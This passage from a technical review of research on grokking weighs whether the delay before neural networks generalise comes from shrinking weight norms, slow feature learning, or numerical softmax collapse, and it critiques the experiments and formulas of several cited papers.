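He ran it five times for addition modulo 37, with 70% of the pairs as training data. Test accuracy was no better than guessing for the first 500 steps and perfect by about step 2,000. The embeddings formed circles, as they do in networks that grok in the usual way. So in this task, reducing the norm among exact fits is enough to find the general rule. This is the best support for the claim that the solution generalises because its norm is low, though it comes from one small modulus and squared-error loss. In ordinary training the second layer also lags behind the first, whereas here it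 was perfectly adjusted at every step.

### A formula for the delay

If weight decay sets the pace, it should be possible to predict how long grokking takes. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose that

T_grok − T_mem ≈ (1/γ) ln(‖θ_mem‖²/‖θ_post‖²).

Here T_mem and T_grok are the steps at which training and test accuracy pass 99%, θ_mem and θ_post are the weights at memorisation and after grokking, and γ is the rate at which the squared norm shrinks per step. The formula is close to the one in *Omnigrok*, but starts from the norm at memorisation rather than at the beginning of training. They prove the formula up to a constant factor, assuming among other things that the network's output is nearly linear in its weights around a solution that fits the data. They concede that their networks are much narrower than the width for which they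 can guarantee this.

The paper reports 293 training runs, most of them with one-layer transformers on modular addition. In ten runs at modulus 97, exponential decay towards a floor explained about 99.9% of the variation in the squared norm (R² ≈ 0.999). The delay averaged 1,000 steps, and the formula predicted 1,251. The learning rate η was 0.001 and the weight decay λ was 1, so the basic timescale, 1/(ηλ), was about right at 1,000 steps.

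The formula is less accurate when the settings change. The table compares its predicted changes with those Truong and colleagues measured, calculated from their average norms and times.

| Change | Predicted effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 1 to 0.1 | Delay about 8.5 times as long | About 12 times as long |
| Learning rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 | About 20 times as long, if the norms stay the same | Grokking time 119 times as long |
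| Modulus from 53 to 127 | Delay shorter by a factor of 1.7 | Shorter by a factor of 3.6 |
| Addition to multiplication, modulus 97 | Delay about 1.2 times as long | About 3.5 times as long |

The formula predicts the direction of the change correctly every time but consistently underestimates its size. The paper's summary statistics look better, with an R² of 0.97 for weight decay and 0.92 for the learning rate, and a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and measured delays across 49 runs with different moduli. But these statistics measure how close the points lie to some straight line, which needn't be the line the theory predicts. For the learning rate, the fitted line even gives a negative grokking time at the highest rate tested.

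Truong and colleagues also confuse the shrinkage rate of the weights with that of the squared norm. If every weight shrinks by 0.1% per step, the squared norm shrinks by about 0.2%. They compare their measured rate of 0.14% with 0.1% and conclude that the optimiser AdamW speeds up the contraction by 41%. Compared with 0.2%, the measured contraction is slower than plain weight decay would produce. Their predictions for the seven moduli also match a rate of 0.2%, although they say they used the fitted rate.

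They suggest using the formula to decide how long to keep training. In 60 runs at the same settings, its predictions were off by 34.6% on average, and it overestimated the delay in 57 of them. The delays had a standard deviation of only about 19%, so someone who had seen a few of these runs could have done better by always predicting the average delay, with a typical error of perhaps 15%. The formula would be more useful if it worked for new settings, but it was least accurate there.

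At the extremes of weight decay, the networks didn't grok reliably. With a strength of 2, only three of ten runs grokked, and with 5, none did, because decay this strong keeps the network from building up the large weights it needs to memorise. With 0.01 or less, none grokked within 15,000 steps. Truong and colleagues attribute the failure at low decay to the lack of a gap between the two norms. But at a strength of 0.01, 1/(ηλ) is 100,000 steps, so the runs may have been too short. The norm they list as "after grokking" for these runs must be the norm when training stopped.

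Finally, they claim to prove that no delay can occur unless the norm falls. In 15 runs on a parity task, the norm rose and the networks generalised without a delay, as predicted. But the proof assumes that weight decay shrinks the norm after memorisation, so it doesn't rule out grokking with growing weights in other settings, which several researchers have reported.

### Holding the norm fixed

A formula that fits ordinary runs can't show that the norm causes the delay, because weight decay also changes many other things. Khanh and colleagues tested whether it does by holding the norm fixed. Three of the four researchers also wrote the paper on the norm-separation law, and Truong Xuan Khanh is first author of both preprints, so any agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

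They first trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 59 in the usual way. The weight norm rose during memorisation and then fell, and test accuracy passed 90% when the norm had dropped to about 55. That value stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the training share increased from 30% to 65% of the addition table. With weight decay of 3, varying the learning rate tenfold changed the grokking time sevenfold, but the norm at grokking stayed close to 49. So far this looks like the upper edge of the band in *Omnigrok*.

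They then held the norm at a chosen multiple ρ of its usual value at grokking, starting after memorisation. These are the median times to grok, at a learning rate of 0.001:

| Held norm, relative to usual | Median step at which networks grokked |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

A finer series with ten levels and 16 runs at each gave

T_grok ∝ exp(7.64ρ),

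with R² of 0.994 for ρ between 0.85 and 1.25. Each extra 10% of norm roughly doubles the time to grok. At ρ = 1.30, networks grokked about 30% sooner than the formula predicts, so the growth slows down at high norms. Four moduli from 41 to 71 could share a single exponent of about 7.5, with R² of 0.996. A one-layer attention network followed the same pattern with an exponent of about 15, though that fit rests on just three norm levels.

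Networks held well above the supposed upper limit on the norm still generalised in these experiments, which suggests that there is no true limit. However, none of the runs at ρ = 1.30 grokked before step 20,000. Khanh and colleagues say that in an earlier report they had stopped at that point and concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. Stopping runs too early could also partly explain the high side of the U-shaped curve in *Omnigrok*.

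The exponential also helps explain why free runs grok at such a consistent norm. At a high norm, generalising would take tens of thousands of steps, and weight decay lowers the norm long before then. As the norm falls, the remaining wait shrinks quickly, so most networks generalise within a narrow range of norms. The delay can be logarithmic in one paper and exponential in the other because the logarithm describes how long a free norm takes to fall, while the exponential describes how long grokking takes when the norm cannot fall.

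Several controls support the causal reading. Networks held at their usual norm grokked at about the usual time, so repeated rescaling doesn't cause the delay by itself. When Khanh and colleagues rescaled the weights just once, the norm drifted back, and the grokking time stayed within about 15% of normal. Starting from small weights didn't help either, because in modular addition, memorisation and weight decay soon overwrite the initial norm. The norm that matters there is the one the network keeps while learning the rule.

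High norms might delay grokking only because they make each training step smaller relative to the weights. Khanh and colleagues tested this by raising the learning rate eightfold, which shortened the time to grok by a factor of between 1.7 and 3.2. Changing the norm from ρ = 0.85 to 1.30 had changed that time by a factor of 19, which is too large a difference for relative step size to explain.

They are more cautious about low norms. Networks held below their usual norm grokked sooner, but no sooner than networks that reached the same norm through stronger weight decay. They argue that high norms are different, because no strength of weight decay would leave a network at a norm of 63 to 71 when it groks. This is doubtful, because their comparison covered only strengths of 1 and above, and elsewhere they report a norm at grokking of about 63 with a strength of 0.3. Weak weight decay may therefore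 produce some of the same slow, high-norm runs.

The effect also depends on the architecture and the task. Many transformers use LayerNorm, which rescales the network's activations and so makes the size of most weights irrelevant to the output. In one such transformer, holding the norm of any one group of weights high changed the grokking time by at most about a factor of two. On a parity task, the norm at grokking shifted with the amount of training data, and holding the norm high had the same effect as weaker weight decay.

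### What the held-norm runs imply about generalisation

In the runs where the weight norm was held fixed, weight decay had almost no effect, because it shrinks all the weight matrices by the same factor and rescaling them to the fixed norm immediately undoes this. The networks still went from memorising to generalising, so the training loss must have driven the change.

At a fixed norm, a network can still lower its cross-entropy loss by producing larger margins. This favours efficient circuits, much as weight decay does in Varma and colleagues' theory. The network may therefore settle on the general solution because that solution needs less norm for a given output, even if the total norm never becomes low. This is an inference from the design of the experiment, since Khanh and colleagues didn't measure which circuits their fixed-norm networks used. In the theorems about the zero-loss manifold,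 an exact fit fixes the outputs on the training examples, so the most efficient network is the one with the smallest norm. Under cross-entropy, the outputs can keep growing, so a network can be efficient at any norm.

Logit size might also explain why networks with high weight norms generalise so slowly. Larger weights give larger logits, and once a network fits its data, larger logits make the loss and its gradient exponentially smaller. The gradient would then put very little pressure on the network to replace one circuit with another. AdamW complicates this explanation because it enlarges its steps when gradients are small, which should cancel part of the effect. Khanh and colleagues have not derived the exponent from any theory.

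A low norm was not enough for generalisation either. At modulus 31, networks held at 0.85 times their usual norm still memorised their training sums, but their test accuracy rose too slowly for them to grok in the time allowed. Khanh and colleagues suspect that a network needs some minimum norm to form the addition algorithm, and that the held norm was below it at this small modulus.

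## Generalisation while the weights grow

In modular addition with weight decay, networks held at a higher norm grok later. Nanda and colleagues went further and inferred that weight decay drives progress towards the general solution, because each phase of their run lined up with a bend in the weight norm curve. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) claims to show that an effect of weight decay is the essence of grokking. However, several groups report networks that generalise while their weights grow.

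Their results bear on two claims, that grokking needs weight decay and that it needs a falling weight norm. There was already evidence against the first, since Power and colleagues' original million-step run grokked with weight decay switched off. Multilayer perceptrons in 2026 experiments on rank also grokked without it. The second claim is harder to test.

### Learning from a network that has already grokked

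Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, trained one-layer transformers on modular addition and subtraction. They first trained a teacher network on 35% of the table for arithmetic modulo 113 until it grokked. A student network then learned arithmetic modulo 107, partly by matching the teacher's output probabilities (distillation). They trained some students using AdamW with a weight decay of 1, and others without weight decay, using the similar optimiser Adam.

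With Adam, the student generalised although its weight norm rose throughout training. It did so even when trained on 20% of the table, whereas networks without a teacher had not generalised from that much data after 30,000 steps with either optimiser. Singh and colleagues conclude that grokking needs neither weight decay nor a falling norm.

However, Singh and colleagues report growing norms only in students trained with a teacher. Without a teacher, on 30% of the table, the network trained with Adam did not grok within 15,000 steps, while the one with weight decay did. A teacher's probabilities carry information about how it solves the task, so training on them can also favour the general solution. The experiment shows that a teacher can replace weight decay, which is a weaker result than grokking from the data alone. Singh and colleagues also describe their method as removing the phase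 transition, so some of these students may have generalised without a long delay.

### An image classifier with growing weights

Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, pushed the norm up on purpose. The starting point was the handwritten-digit experiment from *Omnigrok*, in which a network with enlarged initial weights (here eight times the usual size) groks as its norm falls. Golechha then subtracted a small multiple of the squared norm from the loss,

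L′ = L − δ Σ w², with δ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰,

so that training rewarded larger weights. The norm kept rising, and the network still generalised long after it had fitted the training images.

Khanh and colleagues wrongly cite this work as showing grokking on images and text without weight decay and with a rising norm. AdamW's weight decay was on, at a strength of 0.01, and the norm fell as usual in the run on film reviews, so only the digit run is a counterexample.

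Under AdamW, a reward of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for larger weights can outweigh weight decay of 0.01. AdamW divides each gradient by its recent size plus a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸. Once the gradients of the ordinary loss have almost vanished, the divisor is roughly that constant. At each step, the reward then enlarges each weight by a fraction of about 0.04 times the learning rate, while weight decay shrinks it by only 0.01 times the learning rate. If Golechha used the usual constant, the net effect was to enlarge the weights while the ordinary gradients were that small.

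Golechha proposes other measures of simplicity to replace the norm, including the "absolute weight entropy", −Σ |w| log |w|. It fell sharply at generalisation whether the norm was rising or falling. But the absolute weights don't add up to 1, as probabilities would, so this measure depends on their overall size. If weights are spread evenly between −0.57 and 0.57, roughly the middle layer's starting range under the defaults of PyTorch, a common software library, halving them all lowers the entropy by about 18%, and doubling them all lowers it by about 30%. The fall in entropy in both runs could therefore come from the change in the norm itself.

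### Equal norms, different speeds

According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large random network contains a small subnetwork that could learn the task well by itself. To find one, researchers train the full network, delete its smallest weights, return the remaining weights to their initial values and train again. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) did this in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* with networks that had already grokked addition modulo 67, usually deleting 60% of the weights. The subnetworks, which they call grokked tickets, generalised with little delay. Tickets taken from the same network before it had grokked never fully generalised.

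A ticket has fewer weights than the full network, so its initial norm is smaller. To test whether this explains its speed, Minegishi and colleagues shrank the initial weights of full networks to match the ticket's norm. Those networks took much longer to generalise than the ticket. The researchers also deleted the same share of weights from untrained networks, at random or by one of three standard methods, and these networks did worse than the full one. They conclude that the ticket's speed comes from a good structure, and that neither a low norm nor sparsity is enough to produce it.

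The control for sparsity is convincing, because networks with the same number of weights learned very differently. The control for norm is weaker, because it equalised only the starting norms, and Khanh and colleagues found that training on modular addition soon overwrites those. With weight decay set to 1, the norm fell to about the same value in every network, so this isn't a case of growing weights. The ticket also starts with part of the solution, because the choice of which weights to keep comes from a network that has grokked, and the pattern of kept weights is periodic, like the addition algorithm.

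In another experiment, Minegishi and colleagues froze the weights of a network that had only memorised its training data, then trained it to choose which weights to delete. Average test accuracy reached 92% after 2,000 epochs, compared with 100% for ordinary training with weight decay. They take this as evidence that finding the right structure is enough for generalisation. The memorising network did contain a surprisingly large part of a general solution, but deleting weights also lowers the norm, so the experiment doesn't show whether the structure or the lower norm explains the result.

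They also trained a ticket with 81% of its weights deleted, without weight decay, and it generalised fully. They suggest that weight decay normally helps a network find good structure and is no longer needed once the network has found it.

### When the smallest solution is the wrong one

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, studied training that penalises a property of the weights other than their Euclidean norm. The total loss is g + βh, where g is the training loss, h the penalty and β its strength. They prove that training has two stages if β is small and gradient descent can bring the training loss close to zero near the starting point. The model first fits its data. It then needs about 1/(αβ) further steps, where α is the learning rate, to bring h close to the lowest value possible among weights that fit the data exactly. The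 result also covers weight decay, for which h is the squared Euclidean norm.

As with the theorems about the norm, a low h improves test results only if the right rule has a low h. The penalty doesn't have to measure simplicity. In one experiment, it measured the mismatch between the slopes of the network's output and those of the true function, which provides information about the answer, and a larger αβ still made the network generalise sooner. A delay proportional to 1/(αβ) is therefore no evidence that simplification makes a network generalise.

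Their clearest example is a linear model with 100 weights that must recover a rule that depends on only five of its inputs. It is trained on 30 examples, so infinitely many choices of weights fit them. With an ℓ1 penalty, the model groks. At their settings (α = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁵), 1/(αβ) is a million steps. With weight decay instead, the model fits its examples but never recovers the rule.

To see why, suppose a smaller model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, with inputs 2 and 1 and target 2. Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit this example.

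| Weights | Sum of squares (weight decay) | Sum of absolute values (ℓ1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.4) | **0.8** | 1.2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | **1** |
| (0, 2) | 4 | 2 |

Suppose a linear model with two weights is trained on one example, with input (2, 1) and target 2. Weight decay leads to the weights (0.8, 0.4), and an ℓ1 penalty leads to (1, 0). If the true rule is "copy the first number", only the ℓ1 penalty finds it, and the correct weights have a larger ℓ2 norm than the ones weight decay finds. Neither penalty finds the rule "double the second number", which also fits the example. Even with a preference for sparse solutions, training needs enough examples to rule out the wrong ones.

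In the model with 100 weights, weight decay can also produce a misleading drop in test error. The 30 examples give no information about 70 of the 100 directions in weight space. If the initial weights are large, their random values in those directions cause a large test error, and reducing the training loss does not change them. Weight decay slowly shrinks these values to zero, so the test error falls abruptly long after the training error. The model still never learns the part of the true rule that lies in those directions, which for randomly chosen examples averages about 70% of the rule's squared norm. Notsawo and colleagues call this "grokking without understanding", because the model has only memorised the examples even though its norm and test error have fallen.

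Low norm is sometimes the right target in linear models. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that weight decay eventually makes the test error arbitrarily small in another setting with more weights than examples.

Different rules need different penalties. Notsawo and colleagues gave a model 70 entries of a 10 × 10 table of rank 2 and had it fill in the rest. Penalising the nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values, led the model to generalise, and the unwanted singular values shrank to zero one after another, the smallest first. An ℓ1 penalty produced no grokking in such tasks unless the table was extremely sparse. So generalisation depends on whether training favours the particular kind of simplicity that the rule has.

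The solution to modular addition appears to be simple in several ways. In a network with one hidden layer that learned addition modulo 97, weight decay, an ℓ1 penalty and a nuclear-norm penalty each led to grokking, with longer delays when the penalty was weaker. With the ℓ1 penalty alone, the ordinary weight norm rose while the network generalised. The ℓ1 result also suggests that Nanda and colleagues' transformers failed to grok with an ℓ1 penalty because of their architecture or tuning, not because sparse weights generally conflict with the addition algorithm.

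### Depth as a substitute for a penalty

Boursier and colleagues recovered a low-rank table with ordinary weight decay. They did not need a nuclear-norm penalty because their model stored the table as a product of two matrices. If a model stores each entry as a separate weight, weight decay sends the hidden entries to zero.

Whether a low norm favours a sparse rule also depends on how the model is built. Suppose the model stores each weight a as a product uv and applies weight decay to u and v. For a given a, the smallest value of u² + v² is 2|a|, reached when u and v have equal size, so weight decay on the factors amounts to an ℓ1 penalty on a. In the two-weight example, the penalty is now 2 for (1, 0) and 2.4 for (0.8, 0.4), so weight decay favours the sparse rule, which it did not do before.

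Depth can even make an explicit penalty unnecessary. When a = uv, gradient flow changes a at a speed proportional to u² + v², so from a small start, a weight near zero barely moves while one that has begun to grow accelerates. A few large weights can then fit the data before the others have grown. Notsawo and colleagues found that such models recovered sparse rules without any ℓ1 penalty, and that adding more factors lowered the error but lengthened training. With more than two factors, large initial weights and a little weight decay, they also saw real grokking, whereas the shallow model had shown only the misleading drop.

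### A jump with only one solution

*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2024) reports a late jump to generalisation in a model with no competing circuits. A linear student with 1,000 weights learns to copy a linear teacher from random inputs, using gradient descent on squared error without weight decay. If there are more examples than weights, only the teacher's weights fit every example, so a preference for simple solutions can't affect the outcome.

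The delay comes from the training data. By chance, the training inputs vary less in some directions than in others. An error in a direction with little variation adds little to the training loss and produces only a weak gradient, so it lasts longest. New inputs vary equally in every direction, so the test loss counts that error in full. Let λ be the number of weights divided by the number of examples. Late in training, both losses fall exponentially, and

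test loss ≈ training loss / (1 − √λ)².

With λ = 0.9, the test loss is about 380 times the training loss. Levi and colleagues count a prediction as correct when its squared error is below a threshold. The training loss gets low enough for nearly all predictions to pass before the test loss does, and accuracy jumps each time. For a very strict threshold, the time between the two jumps is

−log(1 − √λ) / (2η(1 − √λ)²),

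where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.01, this gives about 40 steps for 10,000 examples, 700 steps for 2,000 examples and 56,000 steps for 1,111 examples.

The student's weights approach the teacher's smoothly, with no abrupt change when test accuracy jumps, and a different accuracy threshold would change when the jump occurs. The student's weights also start at the same typical size as the teacher's, so their norm ends close to its starting value. Levi and colleagues conclude that this kind of grokking is an artefact of how they measure accuracy, and that a late jump need not mean a change from memorising to understanding.

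This is a good reason to check the loss and the network's internals before interpreting an accuracy curve. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the late drop in test loss and the growth of the addition algorithm are both evidence of a real change. Levi and colleagues say that their mechanism is not a general theory of grokking and does not produce the special weight structures seen in other work, though they report preliminary results on modular addition that are consistent with their mechanism.

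In *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, Beck, Levi and Bar-Sinay also found grokking in logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, so the effect isn't limited to squared error. When a straight boundary can almost separate the two classes in the training data, the model may overfit for an arbitrarily long time before it converges to the right answer.

### Defending the norm

The norm account has three main defences against these results. One is that the norm needed to produce a given logit may fall even as the total norm grows. Another is that gradient descent tends towards efficient solutions even without weight decay. The last is that a falling norm could be sufficient for grokking in some tasks without being necessary in all. The table shows which results still count against the account under each defence.

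| Result | Norm per logit may fall | Gradient descent has its own preference | Sufficient, not necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, distilled students | No | No | No |
| Golechha, digits | If the loss was squared error | If the loss was squared error | No |
| Minegishi and colleagues, tickets | No | No | No |
| Notsawo and colleagues, modular addition with ℓ1 | No | Yes | No |
| Notsawo and colleagues, sparse rule in a shallow model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
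| Levi and colleagues, linear student | Yes | Yes | No |

The first defence matters most for classifiers, whose logits can keep growing. If the logits grow more than the rise in norm alone would produce, the network has become more efficient, as Varma and colleagues' theory requires. Singh and colleagues argue that the rising norms they observed contradict this theory, but they report only the total norm.

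How to interpret the growing norm in Golechha's digit run depends on the loss. The paper's text describes cross-entropy, but its list of settings gives squared error. Squared error seems more likely, because Golechha copied the setup from *Omnigrok*, which used squared error for digits according to Minegishi and colleagues. Under squared error, a network that fits its training images has outputs close to fixed targets, so when its weight norm grows, the norm per unit of output grows too. The run would then be the best counterexample from a real image task, although it depends on a value of δ that Golechha found by manual search.

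Depth gives the second defence some independent support, since it can make gradient descent favour sparse or low-rank solutions without a penalty. In *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025), a network with default initial weights and no weight decay did not grok on a task from physics. This result doesn't necessarily count against the defence, because the initial weights matter too and the lack of weight decay may not explain the failure. The defence does fail for Notsawo and colleagues' modular-addition network, where changing the strength of the ℓ1 penalty changed the delay, so the penalty at least partly determined when the network generalised. It also fails for their shallow sparse model, because gradient descent starting from zero leads to the fit with the smallest norm, which is the wrong one.

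Most of the counterexamples don't rebut the last defence. Golechha claims to prove that weight norms are not the cause of grokking, but one network that generalises with a rising norm can't prove this for other networks. Khanh and colleagues changed the grokking time of modular-addition networks by changing their norm, and the digit run doesn't contradict that. Only the example of a sparse rule in a shallow model challenges the claim that a low norm is sufficient for generalisation, because the norm falls as far as the data allow and the model still gets unseen examples wrong.

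## Slow feature learning and stalled optimisation as rival causes

If a network can generalise while its weights grow, something other than shrinking weights must be able to cause the delay in generalisation. One candidate is slow feature learning, in which the network's initial features take a long time to change. The other is stalled optimisation, in which growing logits cause rounding errors that stop the network from learning. At first sight, neither account needs a preference for simple solutions.

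### Lazy and rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, build on the fact that a network can fit data without changing much inside. A network's output f depends on its weights in a complicated way, but close to the starting weights w₀ the relationship is nearly linear:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

Here ∇f(w₀, x) lists how much the output for input x would change if each weight changed slightly. These slopes act as the network's features. Training is lazy if they stay almost constant, and the network then behaves like a linear model with fixed, random features. Training is rich if they change substantially.

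A lazy network's output can still change a lot. Suppose a model with one weight w has output α(w² − 1), where α is a fixed output scale. The weight starts at 1, and the target output is also 1. With α = 1, the weight has to grow to 1.41, and the slope of w² grows by 41%. With α = 100, the weight only has to reach 1.005, and the slope grows by 0.5%. A large output scale therefore makes a network lazy. So do larger initial weights, smaller targets and, under the usual settings, greater width.

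Some rules take far more examples to learn when a network's features are fixed. In Kumar and colleagues' main example, a network with D inputs has to learn ½(β·x)², which depends on the input only through one hidden direction β. The initial features favour linear functions. A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to learn a quadratic rule like this one, while a rich network needs on the order of D. With 100 inputs, that is roughly 10,000 examples against 100, ignoring constants. If the number of examples falls between those two, a lazy network can fit them but can't learn the rule unless its features start to change later.

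Kumar and colleagues conclude that grokking occurs under three conditions:

1. The initial features suit the task badly.
2. The training set is large enough for a rich network to learn the rule, but not so large that fitting it already means generalising.
3. Training starts out lazy.

They also split the test error into parts to find the source of the delay. Early in training, the linear component of the network's output grew, although the true rule has no linear component, and test loss rose. After one or two thousand epochs, the weights began to align with β and test loss fell. Training used plain gradient descent without weight decay, and the weight norm increased.

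### Switching grokking on and off

If lazy training causes the delay, changing α should change the delay even when the initial weights stay the same. On the quadratic task, a larger α lengthened the delay and a small α removed it. At very large α, the network never learned good features and its final test loss stayed high.

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues produced grokking on handwritten digits by enlarging the initial weights, and Kumar and colleagues also made this grokking vanish by lowering α. In a two-layer network, they found that multiplying the initial weights by some factor has about the same effect as multiplying α by the square of that factor. They argue that large initial weights delay generalisation because they make a network lazy, not because general solutions have small norms. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still called the causal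 link between norm and delay unclear. Khanh and colleagues later established a causal link for modular addition by holding the norm fixed during training, but a network held at a high norm may also be lazier, so their result doesn't rule out either explanation.

Kumar and colleagues then varied how well the initial features suited the task. They gave random inputs different sets of artificial labels, ranked by how easily the initial features could fit them. The network generalised immediately with the easiest set, grokked with the 70th easiest, and never generalised with the 100th. On the quadratic task, worse initial features lengthened the delay but led to a lower final test loss, because the network had to learn better features.

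They also trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23, with squared-error loss and no weight decay, and it grokked while its norm rose. This is harder for the circuit-efficiency theory to explain than a growing norm under cross-entropy, because with squared error the extra norm can't be attributed to a push for larger logits. The grokking was mild, though, and the network trained on 90% of the addition table, which left only about 53 sums for testing.

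*Position* (2025), a paper on simple models of training, concludes that grokking is just a special case of a badly initialised network. This seems fair for the quadratic task, but it is much less certain for the transformers that made grokking famous.

### Does the dial measure laziness in transformers?

Kumar and colleagues report that α also controls grokking in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. At α = 0.15, the delay almost disappeared. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, think something other than laziness produced this result.

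With squared error and plain gradient descent, gradients grow roughly as α², so Kumar and colleagues divide the learning rate by α² to compensate. But the transformer is trained with AdamW, which already divides each gradient by its recent size, so the correction makes the size of the updates depend on α. At α = 0.15, it multiplies the learning rate by 44. Common software also multiplies weight decay by the learning rate, so each step shrinks the weights 44 times as much. Raising either the learning rate or the weight decay is known to speed up grokking.

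When Singh, Misra and Orvieto applied the correction, networks with a higher α grokked later, as in the original experiment. When they instead kept the learning rate at 0.001, networks with a higher α generalised sooner. They conclude that, in this setting, α mostly changes how sharply the network's scores turn into probabilities.

The same problem could explain an experiment that Kumar and colleagues offer as evidence that weight decay ends lazy training. With α = 0.5 and a weight decay of 1, the transformer grokked. Raising weight decay to 5 removed the delay in generalisation, and then raising α to 1.4 brought it back. They interpret this as extra laziness cancelling out the extra weight decay. But if they divided the learning rate by α² here too, the weight shrinkage per step in the three runs was in the ratio 4 to 20 to 2.6. The delay would then have been absent only in the run with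 the strongest shrinkage, so differences in shrinkage could explain the results without laziness.

Kumar and colleagues found that the transformer departed from its linear approximation very early and still grokked. They describe the shift from lazy to rich training as a sufficient but not a necessary mechanism for grokking.

Singh, Misra and Orvieto looked for other causes of the delay by inserting layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, at different points in the transformer. The network generalised fastest when they normalised only the input to the MLP. It generalised more slowly when they also normalised the input to attention, and normalising only the input to attention helped very little. Within attention, normalising the vectors that carry information sped up generalisation considerably, but when they normalised the vectors that determine where the information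 comes from, the network failed to generalise within 10,000 epochs.

They argue that the network can memorise by using the length of the vectors that enter the MLP, and that normalisation prevents this. During ordinary training, they repeatedly measured what the training loss would be with those lengths removed. It was far higher than the actual loss while the network was memorising, and it dropped as the network grokked. How fast a network fitted its training data didn't predict how soon it would generalise. So the architecture can greatly change the length of the delay under the same training recipe, which we would not expect if weight decay alone explained the delay.

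### Features that improve slowly

If early training were strictly lazy, the features should hardly improve until grokking begins. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, tested this on modular addition, permutations and parity. They divided each network into an encoder (everything before the last layer) and a readout (the last layer).

They judged the encoder by its critical dimension. To find it, they projected the encoder's output onto randomly chosen directions and counted how many were needed for a linear boundary to separate the classes at least half the time. A good encoder keeps the classes so far apart that only a few are needed.

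The critical dimension fell throughout training. Depending on the task and architecture, roughly 20% to 80% of the total fall on training examples came before grokking onset, as did 5% to 50% of the fall on test examples. Chou and colleagues conclude that networks do learn features before onset, but slowly. The upper ends of those ranges support this conclusion, but a case where 95% of the fall on test examples comes after onset looks much like what the lazy account predicts.

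Chou and colleagues measured how much a gradient step on the readout, the network's last layer, would help separate the classes, given the current encoder. The step helped much more on training examples than on test examples. This gap was largest after the network reached perfect training accuracy but before grokking began. It shrank as the network generalised, and was much smaller in comparison networks that didn't grok. So the readout seems to adapt quickly to the training examples, before the slower encoder has learned features that generalise.

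This corrects the account by Kumar and colleagues more than it refutes it. Training is fully lazy only in the limit of infinite α, and at any finite α the features move a little. Training therefore doesn't split into two cleanly separated phases, but slow feature learning could still explain the delay, and the readout measurements arguably strengthen the case for it.

Chou and colleagues repeated the *Omnigrok* digit experiment, with its enlarged initial weights and 1,000 images, and found that the encoder deteriorated during the delay before test accuracy rose. When they trained a fresh readout on the encoder at successive points, its accuracy fell. With standard initial weights and more images, both the delay and the deterioration disappeared. On this evidence, the late rise in test accuracy on digits is partly a recovery from damage that the setup caused. Liu and colleagues and Kumar and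 colleagues both use this experiment to link grokking to real data, so it supports their accounts less than it first appears to.

### When the loss rounds to zero

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) instead ask, in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, why networks so often fail to grok without weight decay. They trace the failure to how computers store numbers.

Softmax takes the exponential of each logit and adds them up, which is where the sum 1 + Σ exp(−gap) in the cross-entropy formula comes from. In the usual 32-bit format, adding anything smaller than about 0.00000012 to 1 leaves exactly 1, so a wrong answer stops affecting the sum once its logit is about 16 below the correct one. When this happens to every wrong answer, the computed loss and the gradient for the correct answer's logit are both exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. A 64-bit format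 only delays it until the gap is about 36.

They trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. When the training set was large enough, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped as collapse set in. It rose further with 64-bit numbers than with 32-bit numbers. When they trained on 40% of the addition table, collapse came before test accuracy had improved at all, which can look like an inability to grok. In another test, they took a network that was generalising and set the gradients for the correct answers to zero at epoch 6,000, and it stopped improving.

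To prevent collapse, they replaced the exponential with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(z) = z + 1 if z is at least 0, and 1/(1 − z) if z is negative.

Suppose the correct logit is 25 and the 112 wrong ones are all −25. The ordinary loss is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, which the computer rounds to zero. With StableMax, the new function Prieto and colleagues propose, the loss is 0.15, so the network can keep learning. Networks trained with StableMax on 40% of the table grokked without weight decay or any other regularisation, while their norm rose substantially. Their output weights also settled on a few frequencies. Prieto and colleagues call this check of the weights superficial, but it suggests that sparse waves can form without weight decay to remove the rest.

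StableMax made grokking possible, but the networks still generalised late. Prieto and colleagues attribute the delay to the way the logits grow. Once a network gets every training example right, it can lower its loss by scaling up all its logits by the same factor, without changing any answers or learning anything new. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling up all the weights by the same factor has this effect. This lowers the loss on every training example, so their gradients all push the weights in this direction. In the output layers, the similarity between the actual updates and this direction reached 0.9, where 1 means identical.

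Their second remedy removes that part of the gradient. If g is the gradient and θ the weights, the network follows

g − ((θ·g)/(θ·θ)) θ,

which is at right angles to the weights. They call the method ⊥Grad. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no weight decay and no initial period of overfitting. On addition, ⊥Grad was also faster than the best strength of weight decay they could find.

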